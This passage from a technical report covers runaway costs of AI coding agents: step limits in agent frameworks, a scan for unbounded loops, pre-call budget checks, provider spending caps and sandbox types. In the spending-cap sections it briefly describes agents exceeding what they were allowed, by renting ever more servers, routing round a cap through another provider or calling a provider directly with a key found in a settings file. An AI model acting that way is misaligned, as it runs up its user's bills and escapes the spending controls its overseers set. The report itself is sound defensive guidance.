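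The losses in the catalogue are smaller than the famous ones. A single user reported the largest, about $2,150, which dominates the total. Khan also found that developers often fixed these bugs within a day or two, but never before at least one user had paid. The lack of earlier fixes is not very surprising, because a catalogue of overruns would be unlikely to include a bug caught before it cost anything.

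*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, 2026) reports a scan of 6,549 repositories containing agents. The scan found 74 possible infinite loops, and manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects, or about 0.7% of the repositories. The true share could be higher, since the scanner may have missed some loops. This figure doesn't measure how often loops lead to bills, because a faulty loop costs nothing until someone runs the program under the conditions that trigger it.

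### Why a long run costs more than its length suggests

Each call to the model includes the whole history, as the Codex README example showed. A simple formula gives the total for a run of any length.

Suppose the starting context is *c* tokens long and each step adds *t* tokens. The first step reads *c* tokens, the second reads *c* + *t*, and step *k* reads *c* + *t*(*k* − 1). Added together, *k* steps read

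*kc* + *tk*(*k* − 1)/2

tokens. The first part grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the second grows roughly with its square. Once a run is long enough for the second part to dominate, doubling the number of steps makes it cost nearly four times as much.

The table assumes a price of $5 per million input tokens, a starting context of 10,000 tokens, and 2,000 more tokens at each step. That input price is realistic for a strong model in 2026, because at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, the Codex job from July would have cost about $459, close to the actual $453. The last column assumes that the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for text it has already processed.

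| Steps | Tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.85 million | $4.25 | $0.69 |
| 100 | 10.9 million | $54.50 | $6.39 |
| 400 | 163.6 million | $818 | $85 |

Output costs extra, but that cost grows only in proportion to the number of steps. If the model wrote half of the 2,000 tokens added at each step, output would add $3 over 100 steps.

Caching cuts the cost of a 100-step run by more than a factor of eight. The formula still has a squared part, because the user pays something every time the model rereads the history, so going from 25 steps to 100 still multiplies the cost by about nine. An agent that waits a long time between retries may lose the discount, which lasts only while the provider holds the saved computation.

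Context limits affect the cost more, because a model can accept only so much text at once. With a limit of 200,000 tokens, the run in the table would fill the context at step 96. If the framework then dropped the oldest text to make room, the cost per step would stop rising, but every later step would still read 200,000 tokens and cost $1. Dropping old text also changes the prompt near its start, so most of the caching discount would disappear. An agent taking one step every 30 seconds would complete 960 steps in eight hours, and the input alone would cost about $914.

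Some frameworks, including smolagents, avoid dropping text. In a discussion that Khan quotes, a smolagents maintainer said the project had decided against shortening earlier steps because this "would introduce silent errors". An agent that loses the record of a failed attempt may well try the same thing again.

The usual compromise is compaction, in which the model summarises the history and the agent continues from the summary. If each summary brings the context back to near its starting size, the average step costs about half as much as it would with a full context. But compaction requires a model call when the context is longest, and it can also loop. Khan's catalogue includes two reports of Claude Code compacting repeatedly, one from a user who spent $235 in four days. The other report's activity log contains references to at least ten more reports of the same pattern, filed between August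 and December 2025.

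## Which limits inside the program stop a runaway loop?

A step limit will stop a runaway loop if it counts the steps that repeat, and most agent frameworks already have one. It doesn't cap spending, because one step can cost a hundred times as much as another. A program that has to stay within a budget also needs to check how much is left before each call to the model.

### Step limits in four frameworks

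LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, represents an agent as a graph in which nodes do the work and edges decide what runs next. Its `recursion_limit` setting caps the number of super-steps. According to LangChain's *Graph API overview*, nodes that run in parallel share one super-step, while nodes that run in sequence use one each. Twenty sub-agents calling a model in parallel therefore count as one step, the same as a single node that formats a date. When a graph has used up its steps, LangGraph stops it with an error, which LangChain describes in *GraphRecursionError*.

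The tutorial site Machine Learning Plus gives the default as 25 steps, enough for about six trips round a cycle of four nodes, though newer releases may allow as many as 1,000. A simple agent alternates between a node that calls the model and a node that runs its tools, so 25 steps include 13 model calls and 1,000 steps include 500. At the uncached prices and 200,000-token context limit from the previous section, the input would cost about $1.43 for 25 steps and $454 for 1,000.

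The OpenAI Agents SDK, a library for building agents, has a `max_turns` setting that limits the number of turns in a run. The default was 10 in version 0.6.0, according to Tessl's *core agents*, a third-party copy of the documentation. OpenAI's *Runner* defines a turn as one model call and any tool calls that follow from it, so ten turns can include far more than ten tool calls.

When a run exceeds `max_turns`, the SDK raises a `MaxTurnsExceeded` error, and the program may lose work the agent has already done. In the forum post *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a user could retrieve neither the final output nor the last tool result, and trying one more round only raised the same error. OpenAI's *Running agents* explains that developers can add a handler that returns a chosen output instead, but its example returns only a message that the agent couldn't finish. Saving results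 to a file during the run is safer.

CrewAI, which organises agents into teams, limits each agent's iterations with `max_iter`. An agent that reaches the limit is supposed to give the best answer it has. In Microsoft's AutoGen, agents send each other messages until a termination condition ends the conversation. The condition can be a maximum number of turns or a test for a closing message, but only the maximum is certain to work, because the model might never write the closing message.

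AutoGen users should not rely on a default to end a conversation. Hou's scan of agent repositories counted a framework's default as a valid limit, yet still found 14 multi-agent chats with no limit on turns. Setting the limit explicitly makes sense in any of the four frameworks, since an update can change a default.

### A limit has to cover the part that repeats

A program can have a working step limit and still run forever. Hou uses the term "bound coverage" for whether a limit applies to the path that repeats. For example, a limit on turns inside one agent run does not cover an outer loop that keeps starting new runs.

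One of Hou's examples is LiteRAG, a project in which a planner asks a model for a plan until the program can parse the reply and accepts the plan. The code ignores parsing errors and asks again, with no limit on attempts. The pseudocode below simplifies that loop and adds a turn limit, to show why a limit in the wrong place doesn't help:

```
done = false
while not done:
    try:
        reply = run_agent(task, max_turns = 10)
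        plan  = parse(reply)
        done  = is_valid(plan)
    except any error:
        continue
```

Each attempt makes at most ten model calls, but nothing limits the number of attempts. If the model keeps returning a plan in the wrong format, `done` never becomes true. The line `except any error` also catches the error that `max_turns` raises, so reaching the limit starts another attempt.

At the earlier prices, the input for ten calls costs about $0.95. If each call takes 30 seconds, the loop can make 96 of these ten-call attempts in eight hours, for about $91.

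The repaired version counts attempts and catches only the error it knows how to handle:

```
for attempt in 1 to 3:
    reply = run_agent(task, max_turns = 10)
    try:
        plan = parse(reply)
    except parse_error as problem:
        task = original_task + problem
        continue
    if is_valid(plan):
        return plan
stop with "no valid plan after 3 attempts"
```

This code makes at most 30 model calls. Because `run_agent` is now outside the `try` block, a turn-limit error ends the whole job. Each retry includes only the latest parsing problem, which gives the model some chance of correcting it without making the prompt keep growing. The job still needs a time limit in case a call hangs. If another part of the program calls this code in a loop, the limit of three attempts is again in the wrong place.

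Hou found a similar fault in an AI assistant that NVIDIA publishes as a blueprint. When the model returns an empty reply, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output." to the history and retries without limit. Each retry costs slightly more because the history is longer.

### What the scan of 6,549 repositories found

Hou's scanner, IAL-Scan (for "infinite agentic loop"), reads a project's Python code without running it. It traces each path by which the result of one step can trigger another model or tool call, then checks whether a limit covers that path. In the July 2026 study, it found 340 suspicious loops in 264 of the 6,549 repositories. GPT-5.5 discarded 266 as harmless. Two reviewers examined the remaining 74 alerts, mentioned earlier, and confirmed the 68 failures in 47 projects.

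| What repeats without an effective limit | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected result | 17 | 10 |
| Tool calls, for as long as the model requests them | 16 | 11 |
| Messages between agents | 14 | 13 |
| A cycle in a workflow | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent | 7 | 2 |
| Nested runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

LangGraph and AutoGen projects account for 45 of the 68. Hou doesn't report how many of the 6,549 projects used each framework, so these counts don't show whether those two are the riskiest.

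In all six false alarms, the loop had a working limit, but the scanner couldn't connect the two. In some projects the limit was a counter elsewhere in the code, and in one it was a default of three iterations. A person reviewing the code could easily make the same mistake, so it's a good idea to keep a limit next to the loop it controls.

The 47 projects are a minimum. To look for missed failures, Hou also ran the Codex agent and a plain prompt to GPT-5.5 on the 264 projects. Reviewers checked 239 places that only those two tools had flagged and found seven more failures, mainly LangGraph cycles, hand-written tool loops, code that coordinates agents outside the framework, and conversations with no effective limit.

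Nobody checked the other 6,285 repositories the same way. The reviewers also started from the 74 alerts, so a real fault among the 266 discarded loops would count only if another tool flagged it. The discarded loops could well include real faults, because when Hou repeated the scan twice, GPT-5.5 wrongly discarded four of the confirmed failures in one run and eight in the other.

Dividing 47 by 6,549 therefore doesn't give the rate of faulty agents, even among these repositories. The collection also excludes private code, projects with no GitHub stars and anything not written in Python, so it probably misses a lot of hobby projects.

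### A budget that the program checks before each call

Step limits are a poor substitute for a spending limit. In one test, Khan ran a retry job with a limit of 20 steps in LangGraph, five iterations in CrewAI and four turns in AutoGen. All three frameworks exceeded a two-cent budget in all 30 runs, so even a low step limit can allow more spending than the user intended. The limits themselves didn't necessarily fail, since the budget was tiny and the frameworks weren't enforcing it.

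Two tools that tracked spending, including the LiteLLM proxy, also went over budget in all 30 runs because they checked the total after each call. They allow one call too many and then refuse the next. For someone with a $20 budget and calls that cost less than a dollar, that overshoot is probably acceptable.

Avoiding even that overrun takes three steps:

1. **Reserve.** Before the call, the program estimates the most it could cost and subtracts that amount from the balance.
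2. **Refuse.** If the estimate is larger than the balance, the program doesn't send the call.
3. **Settle.** After the call, the program looks up the actual cost and returns the difference to the balance.

Suppose $1.00 is left and the next call has 60,000 input tokens and a limit of 4,000 output tokens. Input costs $5 per million tokens and output costs $30 per million. The input will cost $0.30 and the output at most $0.12, so the program reserves $0.42. The model writes only 800 tokens, so the call costs $0.324. The program returns the unused $0.096, which leaves a balance of $0.676.

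A second identical call leaves $0.352 in the budget. The program blocks a third because it would have to reserve $0.42, although the call would probably have cost only $0.324. As long as no estimate is too low, total spending can't exceed the budget, but some of the budget may go unused.

How much goes unused depends on the estimate. Khan's default method uses the length of the request in bytes plus a safety margin. On average it reserved 6.2 times the actual cost, with a median of 2.5. Asking the provider to count the tokens first brought the ratio close to 1 but added roughly one to two seconds per call. In a trial with a five-cent budget, the default method allowed 22 of 40 tasks, which cost $0.0404 in total. At the average cost per task, the leftover money would have paid for about five more.

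Khan's program is written in Rust, whose compiler can reject code that spends the same budget twice. A single agent doesn't need this check, since in Khan's own comparison a four-line Python counter with the same estimates stayed within budget just as reliably.

Reasoning models are harder to budget for because providers charge for the hidden tokens they produce before answering. According to Khan, the usual limit on output tokens doesn't cover these hidden tokens, and early estimates of them were off by about a factor of ten before tuning. If the model in the example used 20,000 hidden tokens, they would add $0.60 and bring the call to about $0.92, more than twice the reservation. Khan recommends limiting reasoning through the provider's own settings, such as a thinking budget, and keeping the program's check as a backup.

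This kind of budget covers only the calls that pass through it. It would not have counted the API requests that the Codex job's scripts made in July, or the hourly charge for the DN42 agent's servers.

### Several agents with one balance

Khan also tested the delegation problem from the catalogue, in which several agents check one balance at the same moment. Three sub-agents shared a balance of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent, and every call cost 23 units. The program checked the balance before each call but subtracted the cost afterwards. While the first sub-agent waited for its reply, the balance was still 60, so the program allowed the other two calls as well. Together the three calls cost 69 units.

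This happened in all 30 runs. It happened in none of the 30 runs with a lock, which lets only one sub-agent at a time check the balance and reserve money. Each sub-agent had to reserve 31 units. The first reservation left 29, so the program refused the other two. Refusing both was stricter than necessary, because two calls would have cost only 46.

Khan built the test to produce the fault and turned off most of the model's randomness, so the runs were nearly identical, and the 30 out of 30 result doesn't estimate how often real programs overspend. When Khan tried other budgets, the unlocked version overspent whenever three calls cost more than the budget and never otherwise. A developer might therefore test it with a large budget and see nothing wrong.

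A simple lock works only inside one program. Someone who opens ten agent sessions in ten windows, as the developer in July did, is running ten separate programs, each tracking only its own spending. The simplest fix is to split the budget in advance, so that $20 becomes $2 for each session. A cap set by the model provider can cover all the sessions, if it stops requests in time.

### Detecting repeated actions

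A step limit set high enough for difficult jobs lets an agent waste many steps on easy ones. A program can reduce this waste by detecting actions that add nothing. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) define a loop as a tool call that exactly repeats an earlier one and returns the same result. They tested agents on CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls.

The small open model Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of tasks when it had its full history, and in 57.3% when the agent summarised that history whenever it passed 4,096 tokens. Losing the record of an action seems to be part of the reason. In a separate test on 300 saved histories, the model repeated its last call 3.3% of the time when the record was present and 48.8% when it was missing. But telling the summariser to keep a list of past actions hardly helped, and agents with such summaries still looped in 52% to 63% of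 runs.

One fix is to block exact repeats of a tool call and return the earlier result. This reduced the share of tasks with loops from 57.3% to 46.7%, but the average number of steps fell only from 15.0 to 14.7, and the success rate stayed at about 25%. Blocking a repeat avoids running the tool again, but the user has already paid for the model call that requested it.

Chen and colleagues got much better results by training the model to prefer the action that had eventually broken a loop over the one that had repeated it. Loops fell to 6.1% of tasks and the average run to 4.7 steps, with about the same success rate. But few hobbyists can retrain the model they use, and these percentages probably don't carry over to a current coding agent because they come from a small model with a very short memory.

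Someone using an unmodified model can end the run instead. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, treats an agent as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. Waiting for several repeats is sensible, because stopping at the first would also have ended the 15% of Qwen3-8B's looping runs that went on to succeed in the tests with summarised history. The other 85% failed, compared with 68% of runs without loops. This doesn't prove that loops cause failure, since harder tasks may lead to both.

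Exact matching misses some runaway loops and flags some harmless repetition. A failing test may print "failed in 2.31 seconds" and then "failed in 2.29 seconds", which looks like a new result although nothing has changed. An agent that is polling, or checking repeatedly whether something has finished, may get the same "still running" message ten times while everything is going well.

Polling is legitimate when something outside the agent is expected to change and there is a deadline, but ordinary code handles the waiting better. An agent that checks a 30-minute build every 30 seconds makes 60 model calls. With 50,000 tokens of history in each call, the input would cost $15 without caching. A tool that waits for the build, with a timeout, needs one model call to start it and another to read the result.

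Repeating a search or a test also makes sense after the agent has changed something. A programmer runs the same tests after every edit, and may repeat a search to confirm that an old function name is gone. A detector can allow for this by resetting its count whenever a relevant file changes. Fetching the next page of a long list isn't a repeat, because the page number is different. IAL-Scan filters out such loops as harmless, but they should still have a maximum number of pages.

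### Warning the agent before it reaches the limit

An agent warned that it is near its step limit can use the remaining steps to finish properly. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding*, tested this on an agent that answers questions about videos, with a limit of 125 steps, or about 42 tool calls. At 65%, 80% and 90% of the limit, the program told the agent how many calls remained and instructed it to stop rechecking and settle on an answer. When too few steps remained for another tool call, the program switched off the tools and required an answer.

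The test used 217 questions on which a different model had failed to return any answer. With warnings, the number of runs that ended with no answer fell from 32 (14.7%) to zero, accuracy rose from 35.0% to 43.8%, and average token use fell by about 12%. The true gain in accuracy could be from about 2 to 15 percentage points.

It isn't clear how much of this gain came from the warnings. Yang and colleagues say the forced answer guarantees that every run produces one, yet 29 of the runs without warnings used up their budget and produced nothing, so the comparison may have switched off the forced answer as well as the warnings. Most of the gain came from those unanswered runs, and even a guess is sometimes right on a multiple-choice question.

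The exact limit mattered less. With warnings on, limits from 75 to 150 steps gave accuracies between 41.9% and 43.8%, which are too close to tell apart. But the highest limit used 19% more tokens than the lowest. This suggests starting with a fairly low limit and raising it if useful runs keep hitting it.

Coding agents and quiz agents need different final messages. Telling a coding agent to commit to an answer could encourage it to rush an untested change into a live project. It is safer to tell it to make no further changes, save a note of what it has done and list what is unfinished. The program still has to enforce the limit, because the agent may ignore the message.

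## Which spending caps stop the spending in time?

The fastest caps an individual can set today stop spending within about ten minutes, or after one more model call, while the standard AWS budget alert can arrive a day late. A cap set with the billing provider also counts requests that a budget inside the program misses. But the provider has to add up the charges before it can refuse further requests, and the agent keeps spending in the meantime.

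### How far a bill can pass its limit

A simple rule gives the size of the problem:

worst overshoot = spending rate × enforcement delay

The delay is the time between spending reaching the limit and the charges stopping. The table applies the rule to the earlier example of an agent with a full context, the DN42 servers, and the theft of a small agency's Bedrock keys.

| Case | Average cost per hour | Ten minutes late | Twelve hours late | A day late |
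|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a full context | $120 | $20 | $1,440 | $2,880 |
| DN42 servers | $272 | $45 | $3,264 | $6,528 |
| Stolen Bedrock keys | $583 | $97 | $7,000 | $14,000 |

At DN42's rate, a one-day delay costs almost the whole bill. These figures are averages, but the rule needs the highest rate during the delay. The DN42 agent kept adding servers, so its last hours probably cost more than $272 each.

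With an alert, the delay also includes the time until somebody reads it and acts. If an email arrives at midnight and nobody acts on it until 8 a.m., the wait adds $2,176 at DN42's rate.

The rule also helps in choosing a limit. If an agent could spend $120 an hour and the cap has a ten-minute delay, someone who can afford to lose $100 should set the cap at $80.

### OpenAI's hard limit disappeared and came back

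OpenAI once let customers set a monthly budget at which the API stopped working. In the forum thread *Monthly Budget Limit Silently removed*, a user reported that OpenAI had turned this limit into an alert without notice. One reply said that individual projects could still have a limit, but others asked how to set one and got no answer.

It isn't clear when this happened. *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents* (Baker, 2026), a post for the software vendor Torii, dates the removal to earlier in 2026 but gives no source. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists hard limits for organisations and projects as a new feature on 22 July 2026 and has no entry for a removal in the previous six months.

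The July Codex job ran three days before the new limits became available. Its owner had set a monthly limit, but the bill exceeded it, so that limit was probably only an alert.

To set the new limit, the user enters a monthly amount and then turns on a separate switch labelled "Enforce a hard limit", according to OpenAI's *Spend limits*. Someone who enters $50 and overlooks the switch has no cap. With the switch on, requests start failing once recorded spending reaches the limit and keep failing until the next month begins or someone raises the amount. OpenAI warns that spending can go slightly over because enforcement isn't instantaneous, but it gives no figure for the delay.

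### Monthly caps at Google and Anthropic

*Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) announced monthly spending caps for individual projects in AI Studio, Google's site for Gemini developers. Google says a cap stops spending about ten minutes after it is reached, and the user pays for anything spent in that time.

Google Cloud has a second kind of cap that applies to one service in one project. Its *Manage spend cap budgets* lists four eligible services: the Gemini API, a platform for building agents, and two services that run code on demand. Rented virtual machines aren't on the list, so this cap wouldn't have stopped an agent like the one on DN42. The cap also leaves storage and other persistent resources running, and the user still pays for them.

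If a user manually lifts a Google Cloud spending cap without also raising the amount, the cap no longer limits their spending that month. Lifting it to finish one job could therefore leave the next job without a cap.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI set hard spending caps by account tier, and users don't have to switch them on. Anthropic's *Rate limits* gives standard monthly maximums of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its three main tiers, and new accounts may start with less. Even $500 is a lot for a hobby project. At Anthropic and Google, an account can also move to a higher tier automatically as its usage grows, which raises the cap without the user asking.

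Anthropic's customers can set a lower spending limit for the whole organisation or for a workspace, a subdivision of the account. For one person, the organisation limit is safer because it counts agents that Anthropic hosts and Claude Code use by someone signed in with an API account, both of which a limit on the default workspace may miss.

### AWS alerts late, but now has a real cap

AWS Budgets, the long-standing tool for monitoring costs, relies on delayed data. AWS updates budget information up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart, and may refresh the underlying billing data only once a day. Customers can attach an automatic action to a budget, such as blocking new servers, but InfoQ points out that the action depends on the same delayed data.

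On 16 September 2026, AWS announced a spending cap that stops resources. Willison (2026) welcomed it in *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* because fear of a runaway bill had kept people from using AWS for personal projects. So far, only some customers on paid plans can use it.

The owner sets a monthly maximum for an AWS project. The maximum must be at least $20, or higher if the project is already likely to spend more. When the project reaches its limit, AWS stops everything in it.

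AWS describes the limit as the most the customer will pay, and its instructions mention usage "that was not charged". This suggests that AWS doesn't charge for usage over the limit, even if the cutoff is slow. To restart the project, however, the customer has to set a new limit high enough to include the uncharged usage, and AWS doesn't make clear whether the customer then pays for it.

Three optional controls act earlier. AWS can block new resources about seven days before a project is forecast to reach its limit, pause idle resources about five days before, and pause the most expensive ones about four days before. These controls suit costs that rise gradually over a month. The DN42 agent would have gone from zero to a $500 limit in less than two hours, which leaves little time for a forecast.

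### Caps on a single run

Under a monthly cap, an agent can spend the whole month's money in one night. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a spending limit for a single agent run on Claude Managed Agents, the company's hosted service. Anthropic adds up the cost of tokens, web searches and running time at list prices, and checks the total before each model request. Once the total reaches the budget, the session pauses and keeps its files. The user can raise the budget to continue.

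The request that pushes spending over the budget still finishes. In an example from Anthropic's cookbook, a session with a ten-cent budget stops at 12 cents. When several agents share a session, each can finish one request, so ten agents making $1 requests could exceed the budget by about $10.

The budget is optional, and a user can't add one after a session starts. For scheduled jobs, it applies to each run separately, so a $20 budget on a nightly job allows about $600 a month.

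AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) announced two controls for AgentCore, a platform for hosting agents. Baker is only partly right to count AWS among the companies that limit a run. The first control limits requests, tokens and connection time per second or per minute, so a slow loop can stay under the limit forever. The limit does lower the spending rate in the overshoot rule. At $5 per million tokens, a limit of 100,000 input tokens a minute keeps the cost of input to $30 an hour. By default, however, AWS lets requests through if the rate-limiting service is unavailable.

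The second control can add up an agent's purchases during a session and refuse the next one when the budget is gone, even if each purchase is small. If AgentCore also runs the agent's loop, a run stops after 75 steps or an hour by default, according to Barking Iguana, but has no token limit until the user sets one.

### One budget at a gateway

A gateway passes requests on to several model providers, so one budget there can cover all of them. *AI Gateway now supports team and project spend budgets* (Philemon, McKenney and Zheng, 2026) describes Vercel's version, which lets customers set budgets for a team, a project or a single key. Vercel refuses a request if any budget that applies to it has run out. By default, the budgets don't count requests that use the customer's own provider keys.

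Zuplo (2026) offers daily and monthly limits and also refuses requests over the limit by default. Users can send those requests to a cheaper model instead, but this only slows the spending. In Khan's tests, LiteLLM detected an overrun only after the call that caused it. Kelly (2026) reports in *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* that small teams on Bedrock can now use AWS's gateway to set dollar limits for each user or group, with the option to block further spending.

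A gateway counts only the requests that pass through it. An agent that finds a provider's key in a settings file can call the provider directly.

| Control | At the limit | What it covers | How late it acts | Who pays for overshoot | On by default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | Notifies | Organisation or project, monthly | No figure | User | No |
| OpenAI hard limit | Refuses | Organisation or project, monthly | "Not instantaneous" | Probably the user | No |
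| Google AI Studio cap (Stephen and Babar) | Refuses | Gemini API in one project, monthly | About ten minutes | User | No |
| Google Cloud cap | Refuses new use | One service in one project, monthly | No figure | User | No |
| Anthropic tier cap | Refuses | Organisation, monthly | No figure | Unclear | Yes |
| Anthropic custom limit | Refuses | Organisation or workspace, monthly | No figure | Unclear | No |
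| Anthropic session budget | Pauses | One hosted run | One model request per agent | Probably the user | No |
| AWS Budgets alert | Notifies | Whatever costs the user selects | Up to about a day | User | No |
| AWS spend limit | Stops resources | One project, monthly | No figure | Apparently AWS | No |
| Vercel budget (Philemon and colleagues) | Refuses | Team, project or key; monthly unless changed | No figure | Unclear | No |

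### Refusing the expensive action

AWS logs a request for a new server within minutes, long before the cost appears in its billing data. A rule triggered by the request can therefore take effect much sooner than one triggered by the cost.

One such rule is a service control policy, which blocks certain actions across an entire AWS account, even if the account's keys allow them. A policy against large machine types would have blocked the DN42 agent's first five servers. InfoQ recommends giving the agent its own account so that the policy doesn't interfere with other work. The agent could still have created too many small servers, but 30 machines at $5 a month each would cost $150 a month, less than the agent's actual servers cost in an average hour.

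Restricting a key to certain models works in a similar way. The agency in the $14,000 theft had built a chatbot to run on Haiku, a small and cheap Claude model, and expected to pay less than $100. But its keys gave full access to Bedrock, and AWS had made every model available by default in 2025. InfoQ argues that existing controls would have blocked the requests in both incidents. This is convincing for the servers but too strong for the theft, because the thieves could still have used Haiku, though they would have run up the bill more slowly. OpenAI added lists of permitted models to its administration tools in May.

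AWS can also send an alert when someone creates a server or applies a CloudFormation template. The alert arrives within minutes, much sooner than a card charge, but someone must be awake to read it. InfoQ also suggests alerts on Bedrock model calls, but these would be of little use for an agent that normally makes hundreds of calls, unless they are triggered only by an unusual number.

### Prepaid credit and card limits

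Prepaid credit with automatic top-up switched off is probably the easiest good cap for a hobbyist. Most customers of Anthropic's API prepay, according to Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?*, and they can't make further calls once the credit is gone. If the account holds $20, a runaway loop can cost at most about $20.

Automatic top-up removes most of this protection. When the balance falls below a chosen amount, Anthropic charges the card and the agent keeps running until it reaches a monthly limit. OpenAI charged the owner of the July Codex job three times in this way. Claude subscribers who have enabled extra usage should check the same setting, because Anthropic lets their work continue at API prices after they use up their subscription's allowance.

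Anthropic's credit expires after a year and isn't refundable, so it makes sense to buy small amounts. Running out halfway through a job is annoying, but it lets the user check the agent's work before paying for more.

A limit on the payment card is a weaker protection. It can block a top-up, so it is a reasonable backup for prepaid credit. AWS, however, normally charges after the customer has used the service. A $100 card limit would have blocked the DN42 charge, but the operator would still have owed AWS the money.

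### What a cap can break

A cap sometimes blocks people who haven't reached it. In *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED "monthly spending cap exceeded" despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a Gemini user reported having spent only ¥9,089 when Google began refusing requests. The errors had lasted about 15 hours when the user posted, and the post doesn't establish the cause.

A cap can also lead to lost data. If the owner does nothing for 90 days after AWS pauses a project, AWS permanently deletes the project's data. Someone who sets a side project aside for a few months could lose its data even if the agent made no mistake. With the option to pause expensive resources turned on, AWS saves a server's disks before terminating it, but it deletes the trained weights of some customised Bedrock models, and the user has to train those models again.

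More often, the cap takes a working application offline. In the July case, the developer's live application used the same Gemini key as the agent's scripts, so a cap on that project would have stopped both. Giving the agent a separate project avoids this.

Willison thinks hard caps should be the default, with a clearly labelled checkbox for removing them. Businesses may not want their applications to return errors, but he expects most people to prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. Hard caps make even more sense for an experimental agent, because it usually has no customers relying on it.

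The program also has to stop when a provider refuses a request because the budget is spent. Several providers return error 429 in this case, the same code they use when requests arrive too quickly, and many programs respond to that code by waiting and trying again. Anthropic doesn't charge for failed requests, so the retries don't add to the Anthropic bill, but any server the agent has rented continues to cost money. The program should read the detailed error code to tell the two cases apart.

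An agent might also look for another way to finish the job, as it may have done in the July session. OpenAI's cap doesn't cover Google's charges, and neither company's cap covers a server rented from AWS. Someone with a $50 cap at each of four companies can therefore lose $200 plus the overshoot, and spending through a saved key for a fifth company with no cap has no such limit.

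## What kinds of sandbox are there, and how strong is each?

The four common kinds of sandbox are operating-system rules on a process, containers, small virtual machines and rented cloud machines. All four can stop an agent from wiping its user's home folder, but they differ in how hard they are for a hostile program to escape and how much they disrupt ordinary work.

Much of the difference between sandboxes is in how they handle a program's access to the kernel, the core of an operating system. A program can delete a file or open a connection only through a system call, which is a request to the kernel. A sandbox either restricts which calls the kernel accepts or gives the program a different kernel.

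Checks in the agent's own code are weaker. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenClaw, a popular agent that people run on their own machines, and three similar assistants. All four controlled file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so anyone who took over that code would also get past the file checks.

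The sections below follow one command, `rm -rf ~`, which tries to delete the whole home folder.

### Rules on an ordinary process

macOS includes Seatbelt, which attaches a list of rules to a process. Codex generates the list and starts each command under it, as Vaughan, in *Agent Sandbox Comparison Matrix*, explains. Suppose an agent runs `rm -rf ~` while working on a project in `~/projects/app`. The `rm` program works through the home folder, asking macOS to delete one file after another. The kernel checks each file's location and refuses if the file is outside the writable folders. `rm` prints an error and tries the next one.

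The photographs survive, but the project's working files don't, because they're inside the home folder and the agent has permission to write to them. Codex makes the project's `.git` folder read-only, so only uncommitted work is lost. A link from the project to another folder doesn't get round the rules, because Seatbelt checks where the link leads.

On Linux, Codex combines three tools. Bubblewrap gives a command an altered view of the computer. In Vaughan's example, the whole disk is read-only except the project folder, and the command has a separate network with no outside connection. Landlock makes the kernel check file access against a list of permitted folders. Seccomp filters system calls, and *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reports that Codex uses it to block network connections. As on a Mac, `rm -rf ~` produces a long list of errors and deletes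 files only inside the project folder.

Commands in this kind of sandbox start immediately, use little extra memory and can use the programs already installed on the host. Seatbelt comes with macOS, while OpenAI tells Linux users to install bubblewrap first. But sandboxed commands still share the host's kernel and can often read most of the host's files.

Container tools often don't work inside this kind of sandbox. Bike4Mind's *CLI Sandbox*, the documentation for a small vendor's agent, lists Docker and Podman as incompatible. By default, the agent runs them outside the sandbox, so a Docker command has the user's full permissions even when the sandbox is on.

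Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says Claude Code's built-in sandbox is not enough for fully unattended runs because it covers only shell commands. Anthropic also offers a separate program, still in beta, that applies the same kind of rules to all of Claude Code. This program blocks network access and nearly all file writes until the user lists what the agent needs.

### What Windows users have

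Windows had no ready-made equivalent when OpenAI built its sandbox for Codex. Wiesen considered three built-in features. AppContainer suits an app whose needs are known in advance, but a programming agent may run almost any tool. Windows Sandbox opens a disposable virtual machine, but Codex has to work on the user's real project, and Home editions of Windows don't include the feature. Integrity levels rank programs by trust, but using them would have meant marking the project as low-trust, which would have let every other low-trust program write to it.

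On Windows, OpenAI's Codex creates two extra accounts and runs the agent's commands under them. A firewall rule blocks outgoing traffic from one of the accounts. Before each write, Windows checks the permissions of both the account and a special sandbox identity that has write access to the project. If the agent tries to delete the user's home folder, it fails for most files outside the project. Setup requires administrator rights. An earlier version avoided this requirement by pointing network programs at a dead address, but any program could ignore that setting.

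Claude Code's sandbox doesn't run directly on Windows. Users need a container, a virtual machine or WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows. The older WSL1 won't work, because bubblewrap needs kernel features that Anthropic says only WSL2 has.

Microsoft's broader system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), became generally available on 7 October, according to CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026). Developers declare which files, network connections, processes and parts of the user interface an agent may use, and the system enforces those limits. It is a toolkit for people who build agents, so someone who installs a finished agent benefits only if its maker uses MXC.

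You can't tell how strong an execution container's boundary is from the name alone. SC Media's *Microsoft introduces execution containers for AI agents* describes a layer backed by a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, that starts with almost no delay. But Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) says that the same policy can run on different kinds of isolation, including process isolation.

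### Containers

A container gives a program its own files, process list and network. Docker is the best-known tool for running one. Inside a container, `rm -rf ~` succeeds, but it deletes the container's home folder, which may hold only a few settings files. Host files that the user hasn't mounted (shared with the container) "do not exist inside the sandbox", according to workmux, a tool for running agents in containers. The user can delete the container and start another.

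On Linux, a container's system calls go to the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let code escape the container. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) notes that several container products for Macs run inside a Linux virtual machine, which has its own kernel. A container on a Mac may therefore be better isolated than the same container on a Linux laptop, although any folder the user mounts is just as exposed.

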